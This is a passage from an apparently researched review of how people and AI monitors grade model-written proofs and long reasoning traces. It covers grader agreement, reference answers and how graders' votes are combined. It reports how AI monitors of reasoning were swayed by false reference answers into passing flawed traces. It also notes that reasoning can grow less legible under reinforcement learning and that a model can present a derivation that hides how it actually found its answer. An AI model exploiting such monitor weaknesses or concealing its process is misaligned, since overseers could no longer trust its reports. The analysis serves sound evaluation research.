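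The graduate and the undergraduate agreed on 86.7% of the 150 solution ratings and 95.3% of the 150 writing ratings. Of the 20 disagreements about solutions, 17 were on the third and fourth parts, where agreement was 73% and 70%. Disagreements often arose because one assistant had missed an error.

Mahinpei and colleagues do not report which group missed more errors, so their figures measure agreement, not accuracy. They also don't show how much of the disagreement was due to expertise, because no two graduates graded the same answer. Two graduates grading the same answers might also have disagreed on 13% of the solution ratings. With only three people in each group, one careless assistant could have had a large effect.

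All six assistants worked on the same course, and their shared knowledge of its conventions may have raised agreement. OpenAI's o3-mini model also graded the answers and sometimes penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. It agreed with the graduates on 67% of the solution ratings and with the undergraduates on 63%. An undergraduate who knows the course may grade better than a specialist who doesn't when the standard depends on what the class has learned.

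### Proofs written by models

Projects that grade models' proofs usually recruit people with advanced training and include no novices for comparison. For *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 evaluators who had a doctorate, were working towards one or had taken doctoral-level courses. They assigned evaluators only problems from fields they had published in.

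First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research, had two or three mathematicians referee each proof in its second round. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) combines their reports on 16 of the proofs into a list of 24 distinct errors. Neither project used less specialised graders, so neither can show how many errors such graders would have missed.

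*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, comes a little closer to a comparison. Several evaluators independently graded the models' answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. When they rated overall progress from 0 to 3, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time.

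In the benchmark's normal grading, each question goes to someone who knows its subject better than the evaluators who did the re-grading. The researchers therefore expect at least one of the problems they saw in the re-grading to be much rarer in normal grading. This is plausible, but confirming it would require specialists and outsiders to grade the same proofs.

### Why comparisons across datasets mislead

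Agreement figures from separate datasets are a poor way to compare generalists with experts, because the tasks differ too. People without special training agreed almost perfectly in BIG-Bench Mistake, where they checked tasks such as sorting words. In ProcessBench, the first three doctoral-level graders agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The experts were checking mostly olympiad-level mathematics, so their lower agreement does not show that expertise makes grading worse.

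Agreement in ProcessBench fell as the problems got harder, although the grading procedure stayed the same, so the problems alone can affect agreement a lot. A difference in agreement between two datasets could come from the problems, the graders, the grading rules or how researchers selected the solutions.

A fair test would give both groups the same solutions, instructions and time, and score them against labels that neither group had produced. Inglis and Alcock's study comes close to this with its three clearly flawed arguments. But the mathematicians had both more knowledge and more experience of reading proofs than the students, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The students were also not paid annotators who had passed a test.

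### The limits of expertise

An expert's knowledge may not extend to a neighbouring field. Weber's eight mathematicians worked in areas such as topology, analysis and algebra, and none specialised in number theory, the subject of the proofs. All eight rejected the flawed proof about primes, but only four accepted a valid published proof about odd perfect numbers (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors). The other four couldn't decide whether one of its steps was justified, although one of them thought the proof was probably valid.

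Specialists from outside a subfield may therefore catch clear errors but struggle to confirm correct steps. If they must reject any step that is too hard to verify, as OpenAI required of its graders, they will reject some correct steps.

Mathematicians also differ in how they respond to unfamiliar material. An analyst told Weber that they had to check every step of proofs outside analysis because they didn't trust their intuition there. A combinatorics specialist said of proofs in unfamiliar fields, "my inclination would probably be just to believe it", at least if the proof was in print. Unfamiliarity could therefore make some graders too strict and others too lenient.

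The apparent source of a proof can also affect how experts check it. Six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's, and four were more inclined to assume that a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. Models often write in the style of a published paper, so graders may give their solutions the benefit of the doubt. Weber didn't test this, but all eight mathematicians rejected the flawed proof about primes even though he presented it as something a mathematician might submit to a journal.

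Less expert readers may trust an argument just because its layout is familiar. Weber describes earlier research in which trainee elementary-school teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs.

Experts don't always check a step rigorously. In Weber's study, mathematicians made 225 judgements about individual assertions. They accepted the assertion immediately and without comment in 122 cases, and after some thought in another 77. In 19 of those 77, they accepted it solely because it worked in examples. One mathematician checked the claim that every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2, including 2⁰, by trying a few small numbers. They wrongly described 6 as "2 cubed times 3" and concluded that the claim sounded reasonable.

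Graders who check a claim by testing a few cases can accept a false one. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but equals 41 × 41 when n is 40. Experts' intuition about when to trust examples probably prevents many such mistakes, but step labels don't show whether a grader proved a claim or tried three cases.

It is harder to say whether experts are overconfident, because few grading projects compare confidence with accuracy. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by models, could mark a verdict as uncertain but did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. Most of the proofs may have been easy to judge, or the judges may have rarely admitted doubt.

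Confidence is also a poor way to settle disputes. In the survey by Inglis and colleagues, mathematicians who rejected the calculus argument were more confident than those who accepted it. A project that always sided with the more confident expert could adopt the stricter standard without meaning to.

Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. One of Weber's mathematicians admitted to usually dismissing anything strange in a student's proof as nonsense, because giving every student the benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing the grading. Annotators with a quota have a similar reason to take shortcuts. But extra time doesn't always make up for inexperience. One student in Selden and Selden's study spent 15 minutes on the first argument and still wrongly accepted it. No one seems to have tested whether a deadline reduces experts' accuracy more or less than novices'.

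### Screening and training

Developers can also test ordinary applicants and train those who pass, but luck can matter a lot in a short test. DeepMind's candidates had to grade at least three of four solutions correctly. Someone who finds the right step 90% of the time has a 95% chance of passing such a test, and someone who finds it half the time still has a 31% chance. The DeepMind team later had to remove some of the graders who had passed, so it helps to keep checking graders after the test. OpenAI's test for PRM800K had 30 questions, so luck mattered less.

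Neither team published a comparison of the same graders before and after training, so it is largely unknown how training affects the accuracy of step labels. The best evidence comes from research on how people read proofs.

The students improved during Selden and Selden's interviews, which took about an hour, and this suggests that even brief training could help. Selden and Selden recommend teaching students to check whether an argument begins and ends where the theorem requires, which they expect to be fairly easy to learn because it doesn't take a deep understanding of the mathematics. This check would catch the proof of the converse, which 11 of the 18 Loughborough students accepted. They also recommend practising on real students' arguments, since textbook exercises are much simpler and usually contain a single planted error.

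Inglis and Alcock suggest training readers to ask whether each line needs a justification, what that justification is and whether it is valid. They cite a study in which short written instructions on explaining a text to oneself raised comprehension scores by 30%. Later research found that similar training also helps students understand proofs. Both findings concern comprehension, so they don't show that the training would help graders find more errors.

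Telling graders to look for errors may have little effect. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices either to check proofs or to understand them, and recorded their eye movements. The instructions made almost no difference to how people read.

Trainers should also be careful about copying what experts say they do. Several mathematicians told Weber that they read through a proof for an overview before checking the details. But in Inglis and Alcock's eye-movement recordings, mathematicians were, on average, halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One said that she usually scanned a proof first, but her eye movements didn't match this. These proofs were short, so mathematicians may still skim longer ones.

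Training can teach graders to ask whether a theorem applies, but it can't teach them the conditions of every theorem, so they also need an expert or a reference solution. One sensible arrangement is for trained generalists to check calculations and consistency, and pass steps they can't verify to a specialist. This saves expert time, but it works only if the generalists recognise which steps they can't verify. The students who accepted the proof of the converse, for example, might not have asked for help.

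## Grading the long reasoning of current models

Most of the graders described so far read solutions of about five to fifteen steps. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, write thousands of words and routinely include false starts and corrections. Graders need more time and attention for this text. They also need different rules, because labels designed for short solutions can't show that a model made a mistake and then corrected it.

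### What long traces contain

The main collection of human labels on long reasoning traces is DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It holds 1,236 traces from early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,000 words, and the longest has 13,246 tokens.

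Harder problems lead to longer traces. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2,339 tokens for grade-school problems and 12,908 for AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "reconsider", averaged 2.5 appearances per trace on grade-school problems and 12 on AIME.

Much of this text doesn't advance the solution. DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work useless. These shares may be too high for reasoning in general, because DeltaBench deliberately selected traces that were likely to contain errors and counted a reconsideration as useful only if it led to the right answer.

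*ReasoningFlow* (2026), by Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, maps how each step in a trace relates to earlier ones. The AIME traces of one model, QwQ-32B, averaged 456 steps, most of them a sentence or less. Reasoning models checked individual steps about 19 times per trace and whole answers about 6 times.

A model's comments on its own work are only a rough guide for a grader. On mathematics and science problems, 78% of the steps that models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 46% of those they criticised. A grader who trusted every "that seems right" would therefore accept many wrong steps. (Another AI model, not a person, judged whether these steps were correct.)

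### A wrong step that the model retracts

Yang and colleagues give a trace that shows why first-error labels work badly here. The problem gives five runners' distances and times and asks who had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6. The table summarizes the trace.

| Step | What the trace states | First-error label | Label under Yang and colleagues' rules |
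|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Average speed is distance divided by time, and these are the runners' figures. | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Evelyn's speed is 3.6 and Briana's is 0.625. | First error | Incorrect |
| 6–7 | Carla, at about 1.225, is therefore second. | None | Incorrect |
| 8 | A recheck confirms all the speeds, including 0.625 for Briana. | None | Incorrect |
| 9 | Briana's speed is actually 1.6, so she is second. | None | Correct |
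| 10–11 | The final answer is Briana. | None | Correct |

In step 5 the model divides Briana's time by her distance. The first-error label correctly marks that step, but the trace would have the same label if the model had stopped at step 7 with the wrong answer. The label also doesn't distinguish step 8, where the model checks its work and repeats the mistake, from step 9, where it finds the mistake.

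Labelling the whole trace correct because the model later fixed the error would create a different problem, since the grader would be approving a reversed division and a check that verified nothing.

A trace's overall score also depends on how the PRM combines its step scores. With OpenAI's early PRM, a low score for step 5 would lower the score of the whole trace even though the model recovered. Yang and colleagues instead compared complete solutions by the score of the final step.

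### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Yang and colleagues label every step and apply two rules to the steps after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct.

These rules conflict on steps that are unrelated to the mistake. Suppose that, right after step 5, a step correctly calculated another runner's speed as 2.8 ÷ 5.6 = 0.5. The paper's definition of error propagation covers only steps that build on the mistake, so this step would not count as error propagation. But under the instructions for the AI labeller, a later step is wrong unless it corrects the mistake or introduces a new idea. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about whether the step is correct, depending on which rule they read, and a long trace may contain many such steps.

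The labels came from OpenAI's o1 model. People with university degrees checked a sample and accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. They saw each label and its explanation before judging it, so these rates don't measure how often people would choose the same labels independently.

Labelling the steps after the first error plausibly helps, but this is not yet well established. Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on all the labels and another on the same solutions with the labels cut off after the first error. For each test problem, each PRM then picked the solution it rated best out of 64. The PRM trained on all the labels picked a correct solution for 79.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for the other, and for seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with six.

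When the researchers gave the second PRM extra solutions so that both had the same number of labels, the two tied on MATH, and the score on AIME was seven problems to five. Labelling later steps therefore seems to make each solution more useful for training. A difference of two problems is too small to show that a PRM learns something from these labels that it can't learn from first-error labels.

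Researchers who study AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as repairing software, often look instead for the error that made the agent fail. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked this error and were told not to choose one that the agent later corrected. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) started from a failed software test and worked backwards to the decision that caused the failure. Two people independently labelled 15% of the *CodeTracer* traces, and their agreement on the critical step had a kappa of 0.73.

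This approach suits a developer who wants to know why a task failed. It would not label the runners' trace, because the final answer was right. It also requires tracing the failure to its cause, which is easier when a software test prints an error message than when a mathematical answer is wrong.

### How DeltaBench groups steps into sections

He and colleagues decided that grading every step of a long trace was too hard for people and that many steps were too small to be worth a label. They first split each trace at blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask, and wrote a short summary of each section. If a section had more than 50 steps, the researchers divided it again. The average trace has 16 sections of about 275 tokens each.

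For each section, annotators recorded:

- whether it introduced a new strategy
- whether it was useful, meaning that it could help lead to the right answer
- whether it contained an error and, if so, the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction
- whether the model reconsidered earlier work and, if so, where this began and whether it was right

The third label in effect marks the first error in each section. Annotators can therefore record errors throughout a trace, but they can't separately label a second mistake in the same section. If steps 8 and 9 of the runners' trace formed one section, that section would count as containing an error even though it ends with the correction. Annotators would have to use the reconsideration label to show that the model recovered.

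According to the appendix, the 74 annotators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry or biology. Three people annotated each trace, two junior reviewers checked it, and five specialists spot-checked the whole collection. The work cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 in total.

The annotators came from three separate groups. He and colleagues gave the groups some of the same traces to measure how consistently people labelled them, and annotators had to revise their work if consistency was too low. The paper doesn't report the consistency rate, so DeltaBench doesn't show how often qualified people agree about a long trace, even one already divided into sections.

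AI graders' scores on DeltaBench date from early 2025 and provide little evidence about current models. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, with an F1 of 40.8 for finding sections with errors. General language models' scores fell noticeably as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. DeltaBench did not include the same comparison for people.

### The load on the grader

A grader has to remember what each symbol means and which assumptions still apply. Suppose a trace assumes in step 20 that n is even, finishes that case in step 35, and replaces n with 2k in step 60. A grader who has forgotten that n may now be odd could easily miss the error in step 60. Some assumptions are false on purpose, as in a proof by contradiction, so the grader also has to remember not to mark their consequences as errors.

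Each step usually depends on only a few earlier ones. In *ReasoningFlow*, the average step has between 1.3 and 2 links to earlier steps. But the grader has to find those steps, which may be hundreds of lines back in a trace of 456 steps. An error may also have no visible effect until much later, when the grader no longer remembers the step that caused it.

People find it hard to keep track of quantities even in short solutions. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates on grade-school problems with solutions of four to seven steps. Nine in ten solutions contained a planted error. Students who read the solutions as plain text took about 65 seconds on each and identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time. They correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time,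 but calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

Other students saw the same solutions in interactive layouts, which kept the problem in view and gave each quantity its own colour. They identified the wrong step between 79% and 85% of the time, and were no slower than the plain-text group. The arithmetic was the same, so the plain-text group probably missed more errors because they lost track of the quantities. Keeping track should be harder in a trace of several thousand words, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any that long.

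Disagreements between graders, like false alarms, add up over a long trace. If two graders agree on 99% of steps and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every step of a 456-step trace only about 1% of the time. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* attributes the need to adjudicate so many of its responses to the number of judgements. Grouping steps into sections reduces the number of decisions, but each decision covers more text.

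No published figures seem to show how human agreement changes with the length of a reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues measured agreement for a common automatic method, in which a model completes a solution several times from a given step and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. Labels based on two different models agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. The method can mark a wrong step as correct because the model can recover from it. A human grader wouldn't make that mistake, so agreement between people may not fall in the same way.

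Measured grading times are also scarce. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent traces, took about 30 minutes for a general assistant trace and 40 minutes for a software repair trace. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace. In samples of the checked traces, reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the labelled segments. The researchers treat this as high agreement, but the reviewers did not label the traces independently.

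Long traces are slow to grade, and difficult mathematics also takes time to check, as it did for *Hard2Verify*.

Fatigue probably causes some misses, but none of these studies measured whether graders miss more errors towards the end of a trace. In *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark of graded solutions in several scientific subjects, reasoning errors become more frequent in later steps, while calculation errors are spread more evenly. If graders tire as they read, they would be least attentive where reasoning errors are most common. Researchers could test for this fatigue by planting the same error early in some copies of a trace and late in others.

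### Whether people can follow raw reasoning

Readers find raw traces harder to follow than short summaries of them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated explanations of answers to questions about the timing of events, and each person saw only one kind of explanation. Readers rated how well they could follow every step without confusion on a five-point scale. The median rating was 3.46 for DeepSeek-R1's raw traces and 4.54 for the summaries. Readers also rated the raw traces as more mentally demanding (4.65 compared with 2.87) and more frustrating.

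These ratings describe how clear the text seemed, not how well people could check it. Readers were also more likely to agree that the summaries had no major gaps, although a summary of under 100 words has to leave out most of the trace. A grader may feel more confident about a summary while having less to check.

In another experiment, people could barely tell which parts of a trace had influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) showed 80 graduates the reasoning of two models on grade-school problems. For each question, participants saw one sentence from a trace and four earlier ones, and had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

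People may still be able to find errors in raw reasoning. In one of the questions, the right choice was a remark that the model would "break this down step by step", which has no mathematical content. A grader can ignore such a remark and still check every calculation.

People can agree closely when the task is to follow the written argument. In *ReasoningFlow*, four of the paper's authors mapped the links between steps in 31 traces, with two working independently on each trace, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92. They had designed the scheme, so ordinary annotators would probably agree less.

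Together, the two studies suggest a limit on what labels for later steps can mean. A grader can see that the text of a trace retracts an error or never uses it again, but may not be able to tell from reading alone whether the error still influenced the model.

Reinforcement learning may make traces harder to read, because developers often use it to reward a model only for reaching the right final answer, whether or not its reasoning is clear. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models this way on grade-school problems, and trained other copies to imitate written solutions. They then tested whether other AI models could guess the final answer from part of a trace without seeing the problem.

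Reinforcement learning produced less legible traces than imitation did in two of the three models. The third showed almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. In one of the less legible traces, the model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A human grader would have to decide whether this was a false statement or just odd wording.

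The two affected models also had trouble reading traces from other training runs of the same model, which suggests that each run produced its own style of writing. If large models behave similarly, graders who get used to one model's style may have to learn the next model's style from scratch. But Sullivan and Koller used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no people read the traces.

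Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting how far a model's language drifts from human language limits the reward the model can achieve. This is less worrying for graders than it sounds, because their measure of drift includes changes in the final answers as well as in the reasoning. They acknowledge that they don't show how much drift is necessary in practice.

### Grading a clean solution instead

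Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model write a clean solution after its reasoning and giving graders only that solution. The runners' trace would shrink to a definition of average speed, five correct divisions and the answer. Yeadon and colleagues did something similar by having each model write one numbered solution per question, but their annotators still often disagreed about where the first error was.

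Grading a clean version of the model's reasoning loses little if the aim is to establish whether a proof is valid, because earlier failed attempts don't affect whether the final proof is correct. The clean version has to be complete, though, and graders have to check it as new work because the model can introduce mistakes while rewriting.

In *ReasoningFlow*, 79.6% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one. A clean solution that kept only the steps behind the answer would therefore omit about four in five errors, along with the model's attempts to correct them. This is a large loss if the aim is to study or improve the reasoning itself. The exact percentages depend on an AI model's judgements of which steps were wrong.

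Those omitted steps matter for a PRM that guides a model while it is still reasoning. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the model proposed eight next steps at a time and the PRM chose one. Such a PRM has to recognise abandoned approaches, empty checks and real corrections, but labelled clean solutions contain few examples of these.

A clean solution can also hide how the model found its answer. A model might try several numbers until one works, then present a general derivation as if it had started there. The derivation may be valid, but a grader who sees only the derivation can't know that the model guessed first. The raw trace preserves the guesses, although Levy and colleagues' results suggest that readers may not be able to tell which parts of the trace mattered.

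Developers who need both kinds of information could have experts grade every clean solution and label only a random sample of the raw traces, section by section. This would limit the cost and still let developers estimate how often models make errors that don't appear in the clean solution.

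## What reference answers, second graders and AI assistance do to grading

Most projects give graders the correct answer, and some also have a second person grade the same steps or show graders an AI model's comments. These aids catch mistakes that a grader working alone would make, but they also introduce new ones. For example, graders who know that a solution's final answer is right may read the steps less critically, and graders who see the same AI comments may all repeat any mistakes in them.

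### Final answers and worked solutions

PRM800K's labelers were given the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues worried that one would bias them towards a particular method. Zheng and colleagues gave the ProcessBench graders full reference solutions, because graders who weren't sure how to solve a problem had hesitated, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. They still told the graders to check every step of the model's solution.

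A worked solution helps a grader most when the model used the same method. Suppose a problem asks how many two-digit numbers contain the digit 7. The reference solution counts 10 numbers that begin with 7 and 9 that end with 7, then subtracts 1 because 77 is in both groups, which gives 18. If a model uses this method but counts 10 numbers that end with 7, a grader will see the mistake at once. But the model might instead subtract the 72 numbers without a 7 from the 90 two-digit numbers. The reference contains no figure to compare with 72, and a grader who expects to see 10 and 9 might mark a correct step wrong.

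Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar fault in an AI grader for olympiad proofs. The grader, which had a reference solution and a marking guide, sometimes marked correct but unconventional proofs too harshly. The paper doesn't show that the reference solution caused this. Instructions can help human graders avoid the problem. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, the guide for judges of *The Open Proof Corpus*, tells them to accept any valid proof and warns that some reference solutions contain mistakes.

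Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues report how accurately the same people grade with and without a worked solution. *The Open Proof Corpus* includes such a comparison for eight AI judges. With a reference solution, four became slightly more accurate and four slightly less, with changes ranging from −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. People may benefit more, since the ProcessBench graders' main difficulty was that they didn't know how to solve the problem.

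### The pull of a correct final answer

A grader who knows the correct answer can easily spot solutions that end with a wrong one, but may also be too willing to approve solutions that end with the right one. Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect in eight AI monitors, which graded the physics traces with and without the correct answer. They warned the monitors that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

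When the monitors had the answer, the share of flawed traces they flagged rose by 30 percentage points among those that ended in a wrong answer and fell by 8 points among the 24 that ended in a correct one. The 95% confidence interval for the second change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the answer helped the monitors find errors in these traces.

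The overall score doesn't show this difference. Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed traces that a monitor flags and the share of clean traces that it passes. The monitors' score rose from 64% to 80% when they had the reference answer. But a program that only compared final answers, without reading any reasoning, would score 89%, because it would flag the 83 flawed traces with wrong answers, miss the other 24 and pass all 130 clean ones.

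The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answers and described them as correct. For 82 flawed traces, the false answer was the trace's own wrong conclusion. The monitors flagged these traces 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error when it had no answer. After seeing the matching false answer, it passed the trace in 98 of them (55%).

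False answers also led monitors to report errors that weren't there. When the supposedly correct answer contradicted the conclusion of an error-free trace, the monitors flagged the trace 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error in a middle step rather than the conclusion.

These results are only suggestive for people, because no one seems to have run the same experiment with human graders. People might check the reasoning more independently, or a correct answer might influence them in the same way. Some influence is reasonable, since a solution that ends correctly is less likely to contain an error, but the grader's job is to find the solutions that contain errors despite ending correctly.

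In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), the AI model Gemini 3 Flash detected errors in 93.5% of 200 flawed PRM800K solutions with wrong answers, but in only 83% of 200 flawed solutions with correct answers. This is weaker evidence that the answer sways grading than the experiment with false answers, because the errors in the second group may have been subtler.

One possible remedy is to have graders label the steps before they see the answer. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with the AI monitors. Their published rates imply that the monitors flagged about 52% of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers when they never saw the answer, 44% when they had it from the start, and 49% when they saw it after giving a first verdict. With only 24 traces, these differences are too small to show whether the remedy works, but the procedure would be easy to test on people.

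### Wrong references

A grader who trusts a wrong reference answer can approve a flawed solution because it reaches the same wrong answer, or search a correct solution for an error that isn't there. Reference answers in difficult subjects can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 faulty reference answers among 99 physics questions, and 14 of the 79 questions in their main study needed a corrected answer.

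Checking the reference becomes more worthwhile as models improve. Suppose 2% of reference answers are wrong, and the model and the reference are rarely wrong on the same problem. If the model gets 30% of problems wrong, the reference is wrong in only about one disagreement in 16. If the model gets 2% wrong, the reference is wrong in about half of them. Graders therefore need a way to report a suspected fault in the reference. The judges of *The Open Proof Corpus* could mark a reference solution as faulty, and other judges of the same problem then saw the warning.

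### Adding more graders

A second or third grader can catch errors that the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how a project combines the labels. Take graders who each catch 70% of wrong steps and falsely flag 3% of correct ones, and suppose that they make mistakes independently. With three graders, a majority catches a wrong step if all three flag it or exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

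If one flag is enough to mark a step wrong, the group misses an error only when all three graders miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, of errors. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of steps are wrong.

| Rule for marking a step wrong | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader flags it | 70% | 3% | 45% |
| At least two of three graders flag it | 78% | 0.3% | 6% |
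| Any of three graders flags it | 97% | 9% | 63% |

Majority voting mainly removes false alarms. It raises the share of errors caught by only eight points and costs three times as much as a single grader. Counting a step as wrong if any grader flags it catches nearly all the errors, but most of the flags are then false. A project can combine the advantages by having an expert review every flagged step, which would be only about 132 of every 1,000 steps.

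### Shared blind spots

Real graders gain less than these figures suggest, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that two thirds of wrong steps are obvious, and each grader catches 95% of them. The other third are subtle, and each grader catches only 20% of those. A single grader still catches 70% of all errors. A majority of three catches 99% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, so adding two graders leaves the total at 70%.

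The majority does worse than a single grader on subtle errors because it outvotes the occasional person who notices one. Accepting a flag from any one grader avoids this problem and would catch 83% of all errors, though that is well short of the 97% in the table. No way of combining the labels will reveal an error that every grader misses.

Taking the majority of several ratings improved accuracy only to a limited extent in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). Online workers judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate, with about five or six ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time on every sentence, and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Raters therefore probably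 tended to misjudge the same sentences.

Experts outside their own subject can also all miss the same error. For *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. One video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. Adding more people with similar knowledge would probably not have exposed the error.

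A better way to handle such gaps is to send the solution to someone with different knowledge. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* could mark a solution as beyond their expertise, and the system then assigned it to another judge. This works only when judges realise they lack the expertise.

### Weighting graders by their reliability

Majority voting gives a careless grader the same weight as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each grader's reliability from the labels themselves, without gold labels. For step grading, it works as follows:

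1. Use the graders' votes to make a first estimate of how likely each step is to be wrong.
2. Treat those probabilities as provisional truth, and estimate each grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate, along with the overall share of wrong steps.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each step is to be wrong, giving more weight to graders who appear more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the estimates stop changing.

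The result can overturn a majority. Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong. Anna catches 90% of wrong steps and falsely flags 1% of correct ones, while Ben and Carl each catch 60% and falsely flag 10%. If Anna alone flags a step, the odds that it is wrong are:

(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) × (0.4 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 2.0

The three factors are, in order, the odds before anyone grades the step, the effect of Anna's flag, and the effect of the two approvals. Odds of 2.0 mean a probability of about 66% that the step is wrong. If Ben and Carl flag a step that Anna approves, the same calculation gives only about 29%. A majority vote would reach the opposite verdict in both cases.

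The method needs enough overlap between graders to estimate their error rates, so it is of little use when only one person labelled each solution. The basic version also assumes that graders make mistakes independently and that all wrong steps are equally easy to catch, so shared blind spots can mislead it. If Ben and Carl learned the same false rule, the method may rate them as reliable because they agree, and count Anna's correct labels as mistakes. A few gold labels can expose this problem. The method also can't distinguish a careless grader who flags few steps from one who applies a more lenient standard.

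### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* combines all three aids. Over four weeks, 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that AI models had written for more than 1,000 competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They labelled whole proofs, not individual steps, as correct or incorrect, and had reference solutions where available.

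About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct. If a similar share of the double-graded proofs were correct, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.80, which is high for such difficult material.

From the agreement rate, the researchers estimate that an individual judge is wrong about 5% of the time. They assume that judges make mistakes independently and solve this equation for the error rate p:

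0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This estimate is close to the lowest possible one. When two judges disagree, one must be wrong, so disagreement on 9.6% of proofs implies an average error rate of at least 4.8%. Any mistakes that both judges make would raise the true rate. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented those.

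After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team began showing them summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini. The summaries pointed out possible gaps or missing steps, but the model had instructions not to give a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, though the team did not measure either effect.

To test whether the summaries biased judges towards o4-mini's opinion, the team had the model grade the proofs too and compared its verdicts with the judges'. Biased judges should have agreed with the model more often after the summaries appeared. The team found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

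That conclusion is too strong, because the mix of problems changed during the project and could have hidden a moderate increase in agreement. A better test would show judges summaries for a random half of the proofs and compare their verdicts on the two halves. In an experiment where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, the team sensibly had judges grade the chosen proofs without its summaries.

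### AI critiques of code

Research on AI critiques began with models much weaker than today's. In an experiment in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique.

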